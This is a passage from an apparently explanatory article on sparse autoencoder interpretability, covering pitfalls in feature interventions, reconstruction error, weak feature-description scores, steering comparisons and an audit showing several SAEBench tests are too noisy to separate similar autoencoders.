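An experimenter can try to transfer the concept along the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, from a text where the vector is $(1, 0)$ to one where it is $(-1, 0)$. Changing the component of $(-1, 0)$ along this direction to match that of $(1, 0)$ adds $(1, 1)$ and gives $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the second number is no longer 0, even though the model never used the concept. The reverse error can occur when a model has two routes to the same answer, because deleting a feature it uses on one route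 may change nothing.

Another source of error is the reconstruction. If an experimenter changes a feature and then puts the reconstruction in place of the original vector, the result combines the effect of the change with everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Adding only the difference to the original vector avoids this. If feature $i$ changes from $f_i$ to $f_i'$, the new vector is

$$x' = x + (f_i' - f_i)\,d_i.$$

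The features whose removal affects the model most can be among the hardest to explain, so importance and interpretability need separate tests. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* had one language model describe the 100 most important features of a Pythia-1.4B autoencoder and another test the descriptions. The average AUC was only 0.551, where chance is 0.5. It rose to 0.732 when the dominant direction in the activations bypassed the autoencoder. When the two language models swapped roles, the scores were 0.669 and 0.743, so the size of the gap depends on which model writes the descriptions and which tests them.

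A useful feature can also perform worse than another method. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a benchmark for controlling the language in which Llama 3.1 8B answers. Steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 42.3, while steering with a direction computed directly from the model's activations scored 84.5. The two methods used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared probes on features with simpler alternatives. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the apparent advantage of features shrank when the alternative could also combine information from many tokens.

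### How reliable are the benchmarks?

Many claims about better autoencoders rest on SAEBench scores. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of its tests. In the first check, Chanin ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope autoencoder with different random seeds. The spread gives the smallest difference between two single runs that is unlikely to be chance:

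| Test | What it measures | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | Whether descriptions predict firings | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | Recognising a labelled property, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, 1 feature | The same, with 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | Changing one fact and preserving others | 0.706 | 0.004 |
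| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Removing a misleading cue from a classifier | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Damaging one classifier but not others | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The explanation scores of fully trained and soft-frozen autoencoders differ by 0.02, just above the limit of 0.016, which comes from a different autoencoder. For targeted probe perturbation with 50 features, a difference must be nearly as large as the average score to be meaningful.

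Chanin also found that, with 500 features, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse as training continued, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better. On synthetic data with known concepts, spurious correlation removal scores were negatively correlated with true quality when the test used many features. Chanin recommends dropping both tests.

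The remaining tests do not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka autoencoder with three seeds each and examined 34 scores. Only seven scores showed clear differences between the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several others, a different variant scored best for each of the three seeds. Different scores also ranked these autoencoders almost independently, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for a group that differed more in design and L0.

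A small gain on SAEBench from one training run is therefore weak evidence that a new penalty, or a lower share of dense features, has improved a dictionary. Results from large probing suites, including the peak near an L0 of 200 described in the previous section, are more trustworthy because sae-probes was the most reliable test in the audit.

In 2024, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic similarly judged their own tests too coarse to distinguish between the newer training methods. They had chosen those tests partly because the scores improved as the training loss fell, so the tests can't provide independent evidence that a lower loss produces better features.

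Chanin could not check explanation scores against known concepts because synthetic data contains no text to describe. Repeated runs give fairly consistent scores for a given autoencoder, but results from randomised language models suggest that a consistent score can still measure the wrong thing.
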